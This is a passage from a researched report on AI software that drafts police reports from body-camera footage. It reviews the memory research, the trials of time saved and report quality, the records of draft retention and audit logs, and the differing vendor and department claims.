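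Officers will probably notice some omissions more readily than others. Chase Amos, the Arvada police spokesman, told Westword that when a suspect threatens to kill an officer's whole family, Draft One may write only that the person was upset about the arrest. An officer would remember that threat and add it to the report. The officer is probably less likely to notice if the draft omits "nothing since", the driver's remark about her last drink, because it matters mainly to the driver. Review may restore more details that help the prosecution than details that help the defense, though nobody seems to have tested this.

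Supervisors are a weak second check because they were not at the scene, and senior officers in the blind study that Adams co-wrote failed to recognize which reports were AI-assisted.

### How a draft can change what an officer remembers

Keith Nachbar, the Wyoming defense attorney, feared that an officer could come to believe an error in a draft. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect and have studied it for 50 years.

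*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research, much of which Elizabeth Loftus began. In a 1974 experiment, she and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. Viewers who were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave higher speeds than viewers who were asked how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. In a second experiment, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely a week later to remember broken glass, although the film showed none. Hundreds of later studies followed the same plan of showing people an event, giving them some false information about it, and testing their memory of the original.

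In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors, then took memory tests and rated their impressions of the incident. The errors significantly impaired memory and changed those impressions, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

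The researchers also tested two protections: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage. Both largely reduced the damage, according to the paper. The same researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), described the protection as partial. The result supports a real review by the officer, but also suggests that an officer without access to the video loses one of the two protections.

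Other experiments had people describe an event with an AI's help. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery. After 15 minutes, the participants wrote a witness statement with GPT, and an hour after that they answered questions about the video. About half, assigned at random, used the ordinary chatbot, and the rest used one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. With the ordinary chatbot, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote, and the group as a whole judged the intruder more harshly. With the interview protocol, how clearly people thought they remembered the event better matched what they actually recalled.

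That study had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show that using GPT damaged anyone's memory. But it suggests that a tool that asks what the witness saw may leave people with a better sense of what they know than one that offers to write the account. Draft One does some of both, since it suggests missing details before it drafts the report.

Zhou and colleagues also summarize a 2024 experiment in which people who discussed a simulated crime with a generative chatbot reported more false memories than people who answered a survey or were not questioned. Some of the false details persisted over time. Loftus later helped test a chatbot that slipped false information into conversations, and it also increased false memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. Draft One, unlike those chatbots, is not designed to mislead people, but a reader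 can remember a false detail as true whether it came from a deliberate falsehood or a transcription error.

Even accurate text can interfere with memory. *Video, text, and memory* found that people who read an emotional interpretation of a video remembered less of its details and gist than people who read a neutral one, whether they read it before or after watching. If Axon is right that its drafts use less charged language than officers do, the drafts could protect memory from this effect. But a draft that says the driver "admitted" and "changed his account" might impair it.

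### How far the experiments apply to police

None of these experiments tested police officers on incidents they had handled. The participants in the police-report experiment knew the incident only from a written summary. An officer who spent half an hour at the scene should have a much stronger memory to check a false sentence against.

Reviewing a draft promptly may also help officers catch errors. Misinformation is more persuasive after a long delay, partly because people become less able to notice that it conflicts with what they saw. An officer who reviews a draft immediately is more likely to notice an error than one who waits until the end of a shift, and both are more likely to notice it than one who rereads the report before a trial a year later.

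Other conditions of police work probably increase the risk. Loftus and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had gone without sleep when they witnessed a crime were more susceptible to false details afterward. In another, military personnel went through a highly stressful 30-minute interrogation during training, and many were vulnerable to misinformation about it despite their training. Repeating misinformation also strengthens its effect, and an officer may see the same wrong sentence when reviewing the draft, when signing it and again before testifying.

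Officers may also remember less of an incident if they review a draft instead of writing the report themselves, even when the draft is accurate. Adams considers this very likely and argues that writing is itself a way of thinking. He asks police sergeants which report they would remember better after a year, one they wrote or one they read. Quinn pointed to early research on "cognitive debt" that compares people who generate text with AI, people who use AI to improve their own text, and people who don't use AI.

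This is plausible, but the evidence for police reports is indirect. It is also unclear how much recall officers need. Those who forget will reread the report, as they do now, and a complete report might help them more than a vague memory of writing a poor one. Officers will have more difficulty when a lawyer asks about something the report omits, or how a sentence got there. Quinn's worst case is an officer who testifies that the AI wrote the report and the officer only signed it.

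### Officers' old habits and old errors

Supporters can reply that police reports never relied on memory alone. Many officers already replay their video before writing, and some use templates or reuse wording from old reports. The video can alter an officer's memory just as a draft can.

The comparison with video is fair up to a point. A recording may show an officer something they did not see, but it cannot invent an answer or attribute the passenger's words to the driver, as an AI draft can. An officer who uses a template usually knows which sentences are standard, but an AI draft does not mark the sentences that the model guessed.

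Human-written reports also contain many errors. Adams said that people have complained about their quality for a hundred years, and gave the example of a busy patrol officer who forgets to record a witness's phone number. Software that asks for missing facts could help. Quinn, who estimated that 10 to 20% of stolen-car reports were false, once wrote a checklist for them so that patrol officers would ask about the keys, missed payments and recent changes of insurance. Adams thought such prompts could be useful, since checklists help pilots and surgeons, but he knew of no evaluation of them in report-writing software.

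The useful comparison is between the errors left in AI-assisted reports after review and the errors in reports officers write alone. Even if the two kinds of report had the same number of errors, officers might be held less responsible for those in the AI-assisted ones. EFF notes that police departments can punish officers severely for lying in a report, and worries that they would be more lenient with an officer who blamed the software.

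### Writing notes first

Adams considers the tools too useful for police to give up. He proposes that officers start from their own notes or spoken words, have the software draft the report, and then edit every sentence. He calls this a "middle-to-middle" workflow, as opposed to an end-to-end one, in which the officer does the thinking before and after the software's part.

Before opening the draft, Lowe might write 25 words of notes: "Driver is a woman. Smelled alcohol at her window. Passenger said two beers, driver one around five. She shrugged when I asked about the bag." Comparing her own account with the draft would expose the wrong sex, the missing smell of alcohol, the invented change of story and the sentence about consent. She would catch the missing "nothing since" only if she remembered hearing it.

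Some experimental evidence supports the first step. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), members of the public acting as witnesses remembered events better in a detailed interview with a person if they had first given a quick account to a chatbot. The chatbot asked brief questions in a set order and did not write the account for them. Officers who make notes would be practicing the same kind of recall, although the study did not test notes or police.

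Draft One's notes box is a poor place for such notes. Once the officer selects a recording, the software shows suggestions based on the transcript before the officer adds anything. The suggestions may help the officer remember, but notes written after seeing them are no longer independent of the transcript. Axon also does not store the notes, so an officer who wanted to keep them would have to write them somewhere else, such as in a notebook.

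A department could require this now without buying anything. Adams thinks officers would mostly comply, because decades of research show that they follow clear policies even when they disagree. The main objection is that writing notes and editing every sentence would use time that the software is meant to save.

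## What trials have measured: time saved and report quality

Writing notes first and checking every sentence would use up some of the time Draft One saves, so the size of that saving matters. The strongest evidence on time saved comes from a randomized trial in the spring of 2024 in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people.

### The Manchester trial

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 42 of 85 patrol officers to receive Draft One, while the other 43 kept writing reports as usual. Barter was a lieutenant in the department. In a 17-minute training video, the officers with Draft One were told to describe things aloud on camera and to check each draft thoroughly. The researchers used the department's records system to measure the minutes between an officer opening a new report and submitting it. They had registered their main analysis in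 advance, so they could not pick the method that gave the most striking result.

The groups did not differ significantly across 755 reports. Which effect sizes this result rules out depends on which reports are counted. The last column of the table below shows the range of effects compatible with the data, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports included | Number | Average without AI | Estimated effect of AI | 95% range |
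|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All but the longest 5% | 717 | 47 minutes | 3 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 732 | 51 minutes | 2 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 496 | 30 minutes | less than 1 minute slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The first row shows the analysis that the researchers had registered, which on its own provides little evidence about time saved. They had planned the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes, but a few reports stayed open for so long that the times varied 11 times as much as expected. With that much variation, the trial could reliably detect only a saving of about 111 minutes or more, the average time for an entire report.

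The other rows are much more precise, but they have a different weakness. If Draft One cut some reports from 70 minutes to 50, those reports would enter the last row only for the AI group, and raise its average. The researchers also ran the analysis on the logarithm of the time, which keeps all 755 reports and stops the few very long ones from dominating. It gives the ratio between the two groups:

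time with AI / time without AI = exp(−0.023 ± 1.96 × 0.104) = 0.80 to 1.20

Reports written with Draft One took somewhere between 20% less and 20% more time than those written without it. The 82% saving that Axon was advertising is far outside that range, as is a saving of 50%, but a saving of 10% is well within it.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the software made so little difference. Many officers already reuse standard wording for common incidents, and the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter every witness, victim, suspect and piece of collected property into the form. A typical report in the trial took about 43 minutes. If the narrative takes 15 of those minutes, software that halves the writing time saves seven or eight minutes, or about 17% of the total. This trial could have missed a saving of that size.

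The trial had other limits. It covered one department, and officers could opt out. They were new to the software, and a police shooting in the trial's last week took up much of the department's attention. The recorded times also included any time an officer left a report open to answer a call. As a check, the researchers compared how both groups' times changed over a full year, using 6,084 reports, and again found no significant time saving.

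### Why Manchester did not buy it

Manchester's police decided against Draft One. Adams said on the RTI International podcast that Axon had quoted more than $500,000 for its full software package, or 23% of what the department had left after paying its staff. Draft One alone came to about 11%, or roughly $250,000. That is about $1,000 for each of the department's 249 officers, close to the price in East Palo Alto's contract.

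At that price, if an hour of an officer's work costs a city $50, Draft One pays for itself by saving each officer 20 hours a year, or about 25 minutes a week. The Federation of American Scientists likewise estimates that many departments would cover the cost by saving tens of minutes per officer per week. An officer who writes five reports a week would have to save five minutes on each, and the Manchester trial's results don't rule that out. But the department would have been spending a tenth of its discretionary money on a benefit that the trial failed to find, and scattered savings of five minutes don't put another officer on patrol.

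Other departments face a different calculation because of how Axon sells its products. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that in Kennewick, Washington, a new contract for cameras and Tasers would have cost about the same with or without the AI. Any saving would therefore be a gain for Kennewick, but its police had not yet turned on the AI features. In Pima County, Arizona, the deputies' union helped defeat a ten-year, $45 million contract, partly because it feared the deal would use up money for hiring and keeping deputies.

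### What officers believed

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Manchester's patrol officers and supervisors after the trial. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time.

Adams told the podcast that these officers were simply wrong. The data don't quite show that, since the average could be zero if some officers saved time and others lost it. But officers who had not been given Draft One rated its speed, quality and usefulness about as highly as those who had, so these opinions probably came from what officers expected of the product.

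Barter gave Proof News another explanation. Editing a draft takes less mental effort than writing one, and he thought that "feels like time savings". Easier work helps officers finishing reports at the end of a long shift, and a department might reasonably pay for it. But it worries Adams, who thinks officers remember an incident better when they have done the thinking themselves.

Supervisors in the survey, who knew their department was trying out the software, also reported noticeable improvements in the quality and completeness of reports. Supervisors who later rated reports without knowing which ones involved AI saw no such improvement.

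### Where the 82% came from

When Axon launched Draft One, its press release quoted an officer from Fort Collins, where police were testing the product, who said that officers were spending 82% less time writing reports. According to Proof News, the figure came from officers' own estimates, which are a poor way to measure time, given what happened in Manchester. By April 2025, Axon put the saving in Fort Collins at 67%.

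Axon's overall figure seems to rest on estimates too. The company told Proof News that the product had saved 2.2 million minutes over the 100,000 reports of its first year, or 22 minutes per report. Kulkarni and colleagues, the team made up mostly of Axon staff, had already published a figure of 21.93 minutes per report, about 42% of the usual time, which they describe as what users "claimed" to have saved. Axon apparently multiplied the users' average estimate by the number of reports.

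The departments that Axon quotes as having done their own studies are harder to judge, because Axon gives only the results:

- The Leon County Sheriff's Office reported that average writing time fell from 24.6 minutes to 9.46, a cut of 61%, in a 90-day trial.
- Campbell, California, reported a cut of 50%.
- Boulder reported a saving of 30 minutes per report for 26 officers.
- Fairfax County, Virginia, reported 418.53 hours saved over three months.

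Boulder's officers supposedly saved more time per report than Leon County's officers had spent writing one by hand. The two departments must have measured different things, perhaps the narrative in one and the whole report in the other. Fairfax County's total is hard to interpret without the number of reports or officers it covers.

Leon County's result is the most specific, and it deserves weight if someone timed the officers. However, without random assignment, officers choose when to use the software, and by default Draft One does not draft reports on felonies or arrests. A department that kept this default would be comparing AI-assisted reports on lost wallets and noise complaints with handwritten reports on everything, including burglaries, so the AI-assisted reports would be quicker to write even if the software saved no time.

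Axon's claims have become more modest. In October 2026 its website said that Draft One cuts writing time in half, according to the Daily Press. But Techdirt reports that Rick Smith, the chief executive, has also said the product could "potentially free up 25% of an officer's time". Kulkarni and colleagues, citing a survey published in 1992, say that officers spend up to 40% of their time on reports. Even if that is still true, freeing a quarter of an officer's time would mean cutting the time spent on reports by more than 60%.

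### Anchorage and Hertfordshire

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, used Draft One in a free 90-day trial that ended in November 2024 and decided not to continue. "We were hoping that it would be providing significant time savings," Deputy Chief Gina Burington told the city's Assembly, but the police did not find any, according to Early in *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*. Reviewing the drafts took up some of the time officers saved by not writing them, and officers also had to add anything they had seen but not said aloud. Burington left open the possibility of trying again as the technology improves.

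No published numbers support the Anchorage result, so it is no better documented than Leon County's. But it comes from a customer with no stake in the outcome, and it matches Barter's account of Manchester, where he thought checking and correcting had used up the time saved.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied ADA, an AI witness-statement tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tested on video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Incidents took an average of 18.5 minutes longer with ADA than without it.

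That average combines two very different kinds of call. When a call led to an investigation, it ran 6 minutes longer with ADA and the paperwork took another 48, for a total of 54. When there was no crime to investigate, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes, for a total of 14. About 11% of calls required a statement, and weighting the two totals accordingly gives almost exactly the published figure:

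0.11 × 54 + 0.89 × 14 = 18.4 minutes

The extra work was therefore greatest in cases where the software had a statement to write. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird calculated that ADA would add 43 to 67 minutes to an officer's shift.

The exact number makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Very few incidents involved ADA, and the researchers had only averages supplied by the police, so they could not test whether the difference was due to chance. Officers were still helping to develop the software while they used it. A longer call might also mean that an officer was questioning the victim more carefully. A witness statement is harder to automate than an officer's report on a minor theft, because it has to sound like the witness, who must sign it.

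Interviews from the same evaluation help explain the split opinions in Manchester. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings, and the researchers concluded that people who found writing difficult gained the most. Experienced officers with high standards gained less because they spent longer correcting the output. One said that fixing a disjointed statement in a complicated case took longer than writing it from scratch would have. If the same is true of Draft One, a department could benefit more from giving it only to officers who struggle with reports than from buying it for everyone.

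Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also found work that the official process did not include. Some staff described a second round of checks before files went to prosecutors. Because the defense may be entitled to see every version of a document, each AI-assisted case was also likely to produce at least three more documents for police to list, redact and supply on request. Timing in Manchester stopped when the officer submitted the report, so it would not have included this kind of work.

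### Axon's study of quality

AI drafting software could be worth having even if it saves no time, as long as it improves reports. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* is the main evidence that it improves them.

Axon recruited 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. Each expert scored ten narratives from 1 to 5 on five measures, without knowing which had begun as AI drafts. Two experts rated each narrative. There were 59 narratives that had begun as AI drafts and 59 that had not. Axon first reported 60 of each, then corrected the number after dropping two narratives, one of which had mentioned Draft One by name.

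| Measure | Officer alone | With Draft One | p-value, where significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 | |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 | |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 | |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 | 0.033 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 | 0.019 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Testing five measures makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common adjustment for this, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.01 here, and neither of Axon's two significant results meets it.

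The individual ratings are more informative than the averages. Experts rated officers' own narratives "poor" or "very poor" 14% of the time, compared with 9% for narratives written with Draft One. For coherence, the number of such ratings fell from 19 to 8. The number of "excellent" ratings rose only slightly. The main benefit was therefore fewer bad reports, which fits Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's prediction that AI would pull statements toward the average, with fewer terrible or superb ones.

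Axon chose the narratives from departments that had agreed to share their data, and matched the two groups for length and type of incident. Officers were not assigned to use Draft One, so those who chose to may have been better or worse writers than the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the same study as covering "113 pairs of reports", which appears to be a mistake. Axon's account gives 59 narratives in each group, and 113 is the number of ratings it analyzed for each.

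Above all, Axon did not ask the experts whether the reports were accurate. A report could score 5 out of 5 for coherence even if it said a driver "changed his account" when two different people had answered the question.

### The blind review by 92 supervisors

Adams and colleagues (2026) did ask about accuracy, in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*. They recruited 92 supervisors, sergeants and above, who had spent an average of nearly 22 years approving police reports. The supervisors completed 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized trial, apparently the one in Manchester, without knowing which ones officers had written with Draft One. According to the ACLU, officers had used it for 20 of the 80.

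The supervisors also did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted reports. They approved about 22% of the reports in both groups and would have sent back the rest, though Adams had once hoped that supervisors would send back fewer AI-assisted reports.

The reviewers found no difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams described the effect as moving a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. If ratings follow a bell curve, that is a drop of 0.36 standard deviations, which statisticians would usually call small to moderate. The p-value implies a wide margin of error, from almost no drop to about 0.7 standard deviations, so the AI-assisted report could fall anywhere from the 49th percentile to the 24th.

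The accuracy result has the same weakness as Axon's. The reviewers rated six separate qualities, including clarity, completeness, grammar and usefulness. Dividing 0.05 by six gives a threshold of 0.008, and 0.038 is well above it. If AI made no difference to any of the six, and the ratings were independent, the probability of at least one p-value this low would be:

1 − (1 − 0.038)^6 = 0.21

Chance alone would produce a result like this about one time in five. Adams argues that accuracy matters more than the other qualities because prosecutors, defense lawyers and juries all depend on it. If the researchers had singled out accuracy before collecting ratings, they would not have needed the correction.

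They also point out that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six qualities. If each score were equally likely to fall either way, the probability of all six pointing in the same direction would be:

2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031

This is called a sign test, and it treats the six scores as independent coin flips. The scores are related, though, because a supervisor who dislikes a report for its missing details is likely to mark it down for usefulness and clarity too. If every score reflected one general impression, six matching results would be no more surprising than one.

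The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that AI made the reports worse. It is better evidence that AI did not make them noticeably better, because none of the six scores improved. Only 20 of the reports were AI-assisted, all apparently from one department, so a few badly written ones could have had a large effect on the scores.

### Whether the reports were easier to read

Adams and colleagues also analyzed the text by computer and found that the AI-assisted reports were more complex, less readable, and written at a higher grade level than the others. This conflicts with Axon's interpretation of its own study, that Draft One's wording is accessible to a wider audience.

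Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found a similar pattern in Hertfordshire when they compared 14 AI statements with 8 written by officers. They used the Flesch score, which falls as words and sentences get longer. A score of 60 to 70 counts as plain English. Officers' statements averaged 63 and ADA's averaged 53. ADA wrote shorter sentences but scored lower because it used longer words. For example, where an officer would write that a man stopped, ADA wrote that he "ceased his attempt". ADA also made fewer than half as many grammatical mistakes as the officers.

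Supervisors' ratings in the American study didn't follow the computer's measure of complexity. People who have read police reports for 20 years may not notice that the language has become harder, though a juror or defendant might.

### What the reviewers could not see

The accuracy ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers. Adams calls the result "perceived accuracy", and nothing in the study's summary suggests that the reviewers watched the recordings. The ACLU concluded that experienced police managers had recognized the AI as a step backward. That may be right, but a supervisor who was not at the scene and has no video can only notice that a report contradicts itself, leaves something out or sounds implausible, and the most dangerous errors show none of these signs.

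*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026, in which Draft One wrote a report on a past case. The draft included a claim that a person with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". Both versions would look equally accurate to someone reading only the report, and the false one would probably seem more complete.

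In Hertfordshire, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compared ADA's statement with an officer's account of the same interview, in which a victim described calling the emergency number. The officer wrote that the man had knocked the phone out of her hand. In ADA's statement, he had taken it from her and ended the call. The researchers did not say which version was right, but a prosecutor might charge the two acts differently. The officer's version also dated the incident to Saturday, February 17, while ADA's gave only "on a particular Saturday night".

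Measuring accuracy requires comparing finished reports with the recordings. The Federation of American Scientists says that Boulder's police tried this in a monthly audit and that Oklahoma City compared AI-assisted reports with reports written by officers, but it gives no results for either. Boulder's audit is the more useful design, though it would still miss errors about anything the camera did not record.

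The Federation's paper also describes experiments that its author organized at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. The researchers generated reports with three kinds of AI technology and found material errors, at rates that varied by product and report type. In one assault case, the information given to the AI said that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility, but not why. The AI's report said the victim had refused to go. A defense lawyer could use that sentence to suggest the injuries were minor.

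The researchers then asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. These officers had not handled the incidents themselves and had no training in editing AI text, so officers reviewing their own cases would probably do better.

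### Old software and newer models

The trials tested software that is now out of date. In the Manchester trial, Draft One ran on GPT-4, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since. Kulkarni and colleagues say Axon designed the system so it could switch to better models as they appeared. A current model would probably write more plainly, invent less and need fewer corrections, which would shorten the review.

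Some of the findings have little to do with the quality of the model.

| Study | Software tested | What a better model could improve | What it would leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester trial | Draft One with GPT-4, May 2024 | Time spent correcting drafts | Time spent filling in form fields |
| Blind review by supervisors | Draft One, apparently the same version | Readability, and perhaps rated accuracy | Missing details that nobody said aloud |
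| Axon's quality study | Draft One, early 2024 | Scores for coherence and terminology | The lack of any check against footage |
| Anchorage trial | Draft One, late 2024 | Time spent correcting drafts | The need to add what officers saw |
| Hertfordshire evaluation | ADA version 1 | Invented details and jumbled timelines | Extra versions to disclose to the defense |

Supervisors' failure to spot AI-assisted reports is likely to get worse as models improve and write more like people. Better drafts may also lead officers to check them less carefully, so a future trial could show a large time saving while a higher proportion of the remaining errors reaches the prosecutor. Researchers would have to measure time and accuracy on the same reports to detect this.

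Axon has also begun to address the main cause of Manchester's disappointing result, which was that Draft One left form-filling to officers. Form One fills in the forms, and the two products together might save significant time. Adams, quoted by the ACLU in 2026, said that no independent evaluation yet supported vendors' claims to police departments.

Doctors use similar software to turn recorded consultations into notes, so their experience gives a rough idea of what to expect. Adams cites a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in which the software saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and did not reduce work after hours. That is under 3% of the working day, a small fraction of what Axon first advertised. The average doctor might save less, because the doctors in the study had chosen to use the software. But a police officer who saved 13 minutes a shift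 would save about an hour a week, more than twice what Manchester would have needed to cover the cost of Draft One.

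## Keeping the drafts and disclosing the AI: logs, custody and state law

The most direct way to learn what an officer corrected in an AI-drafted report is to compare the finished report with the draft, which is possible only if somebody kept the draft. Draft One gave departments no way to keep drafts until late 2025, when Axon added one after California passed a law on AI-drafted reports. The records that survive still depend on the state, the department's settings and sometimes how long the department keeps its video.

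### What a complete record would hold

Suppose that a year after Officer Lowe's traffic stop, a judge asks why her report accuses the driver of changing his account. A full answer would need seven items.

| Item | What it would show in Lowe's case |
|---|---|
| Recording | Two different people answered the question about drinking |
| Auto-transcript | The speech recognizer gave both answers to Speaker 2 |
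| Officer's notes | Whether Lowe told the software that she smelled alcohol |
| Model version and instructions | Whether the vendor told the model to point out contradictions |
| Original AI draft | The model wrote "changed his account" |
| Edits | What Lowe altered, and when |
| Final text | What Lowe signed |

Anyone checking the report would need the transcript to tell whether the speech recognizer or the language model had merged the two speakers, and the original draft to tell whether Lowe or the software chose the accusing words.

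The edit history is probably the easiest item to do without, because anyone can work out the net changes by comparing the original draft with the final text. The history would mainly add when each change was made. A defense lawyer would want to know if Lowe replaced "did not object" with a fuller account of the driver's consent only after she found drugs in the bag.

The vendor's instructions to the model matter because the vendor can have an interest in what the report contains. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) points out that companies selling report-writing software often sell police other technology too. They may prefer that reports leave out awkward details about those products or mention the products only favorably. Axon, for example, makes the Taser, and its Draft One software may draft the report of an incident in which an officer fired one. Stanley's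 argument is about incentives, and a department could check whether they had affected a particular report only if someone had kept the instructions the model received that day.

### Custody of the video file

Police already keep careful records of body-camera video. Chain of custody is the documented history of who held or changed a piece of evidence. For a seized knife, it may be a sealed bag with a list of signatures. For video, the storage system keeps the list. Axon's system logs when an officer signs in, uploads a video or opens a piece of evidence, according to EFF.

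Evidence systems usually also compute a fingerprint of each file, called a hash. The software runs every byte of the file through a formula that produces a short number. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit number, so the number of possible fingerprints is:

2^256 ≈ 1.2 × 10^77

Changing a single pixel of the video gives a completely different fingerprint. If the fingerprint at trial matches the one from upload, the lawyers can be confident that nobody has altered the file since.

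A hash would help much less with a report than with video, because video should stay unchanged while the officer is supposed to correct a draft. A matching hash on the final report would prove that nobody had changed it since Lowe signed, but not who wrote each sentence. To show that, a department needs the successive versions and a record of who produced each one. Ordinary word processors can already track changes, as EFF notes.

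### The erased drafts

In July 2025 EFF reported that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. An officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. If an officer used the software to write several drafts about the same incident, nobody could check afterward whether they differed.

Axon had chosen this design. At a roundtable about the product, the company's senior product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors' offices. He added that departments would not have to worry about extra copies. Another Axon executive compared the drafts to those an officer makes in a word processor, which nobody expects the officer to save.

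The comparison works for the officer's own edits but not for the software's text, because a lawyer can ask Lowe under oath why she wrote a sentence and then deleted it, but cannot question a language model. EFF argues that the version Axon sent to the officer and the version the officer edited are two records by two different parties.

If the defense has a right to a document, the work of handing it over is a poor reason to destroy it. That work is still a real burden, as the extra paperwork expected in Hertfordshire suggests, and a prosecutor with hundreds of open cases might reasonably not want more documents to redact.

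Storage space was never the obstacle. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, identified more than 3,000 Draft One reports from December 2024 to March 2025. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the original drafts of all of them would have come to:

3,000 × 3 kilobytes = 9 megabytes

That is less than a typical minute of body-camera video.

Comparing drafts with reports was also technically possible. By June 2025 Axon was offering a voluntary program that compared the two texts, so its software had to hold both at least briefly. Axon planned to keep the resulting summaries for up to seven years, unless a customer asked for earlier deletion. If a department left the program, Axon would delete the data it had extracted but keep the anonymized findings indefinitely. Axon could therefore study how participating officers corrected the software, which their own chiefs could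 not do at the time.

### The retention setting

Axon announced in its guide that a feature for keeping original AI drafts would be released in December 2025, and linked it to new legislation that requires departments to keep them. The guide's May 2026 edition still describes the release in the future tense but explains the settings in detail. The feature is available only to American law enforcement.

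The setting that stores drafts is off by default. Axon's reason is that departments should update their policies and retention schedules first. That is a fair reason for the first few months, but a department that never turns the setting on keeps no drafts.

When a department turns the setting on, the software saves only the text that the officer reviews before inserting it into the report. It does not save edited versions, and it leaves out planted errors, headers and footers because it adds them afterward. It is unclear from the guide which version the software saves if the officer pressed "Shorter" or added details and had the software rewrite the draft. If an officer generated three versions and inserted one, the software might save only one or several.

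Axon still does not store what the officer types or says in the notes box, which makes the saved draft harder to interpret. Suppose Lowe types, "Smelled alcohol at her window." The model includes this in its draft, which the department saves with a label marking it as AI-generated. A lawyer who compared the draft with the final report would find the smell in both and conclude that the software had supplied it. Since nobody on the recording mentioned a smell, it would look like a hallucination. The log would record only that Lowe had added something.

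How long a saved draft lasts depends on which Axon product the department uses.

| Where the officer writes | When the software deletes the original draft |
|---|---|
| Axon Evidence, with another company's records system | Never, unless the department ties drafts to its video. Then the software deletes a draft once it has deleted every recording behind it. |
| Axon Records | When the department expunges the report, or redacts the narrative while partly sealing it |
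| Axon Standards | Never |

Drafts that officers make without any recording, from narration alone, also stay indefinitely in Axon Evidence.

If a department keeps drafts only as long as the video, a draft can be deleted long before the report. For example, if the department deletes routine footage after two years and keeps its reports for ten, the draft would be missing for the last eight. Axon advises departments that keep reports longer than video not to use this option. It also warns Axon Records customers to download original drafts before partly sealing a case, since the software deletes the whole draft even if the department redacts only one name in the narrative.

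### What the audit logs record

The logs existed before the retention setting, and Axon has long pointed to them as the way to check on Draft One. EFF obtained examples in 2025 and found that they revealed little. According to the 2026 guide, they now contain these entries:

| Event | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Officer requests a draft | Name, IP address, recordings, incident type, charge level, whether there was an arrest, and whether the officer narrated or typed details |
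| Software generates the draft | That it succeeded |
| Officer signs the acknowledgment | Name and full text of the statement |
| Administrator changes a setting | Which setting changed |
| Someone downloads an original draft, or the software deletes one | That it happened |

A supervisor could use these entries to identify officers who sign drafts without reading them. The entries show when the officer requested the draft and when the officer signed, and the time between them is the longest the review could have taken. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word draft, so an officer who regularly signs after 40 seconds is not reading the drafts before signing. A gap of an hour doesn't prove that the officer spent it reviewing the draft, because the officer might have answered another call. And in departments like Aurora's, where officers copy the draft first and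 edit it elsewhere, an officer may have reviewed the draft even if the gap is short.

The entries do not include the officer's edits. The guide also lists no entry for the model's version or the instructions it received. Axon can switch Draft One to a newer model, so two drafts logged six months apart could have come from different models, and the log would not show it.

For a long time, departments could not easily tell which of their reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list because the reports "are not searchable". Palm Beach County could produce one only because its reports carried a disclosure at the bottom, which let a clerk search for the words "draft one".

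In Frederick, Colorado, the police struggled in August 2024 to answer a journalist's request for AI-assisted reports. An Axon representative first told them that there was no filter for them and that they would have to go through each officer's log. Axon then found that it tracked the reports internally, and it exported the list for the police.

Tracking the use of AI drafting has become easier. Axon's 2026 guide describes a usage report that covers every officer in a department, or a chosen group, over any range of dates. Departments that use another company's records system can see which recordings officers drafted from, but they still have to match those recordings to finished reports themselves.

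Other vendors keep logs too. Mark43, which supplies records software to more than 300 public safety agencies, sells ReportAI, which drafts from dispatch records as well as body-camera footage. ReportAI keeps audit logs of AI-assisted activity, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026). Mark43 counted dozens of agencies that were using, testing or evaluating its AI features.

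### California's law

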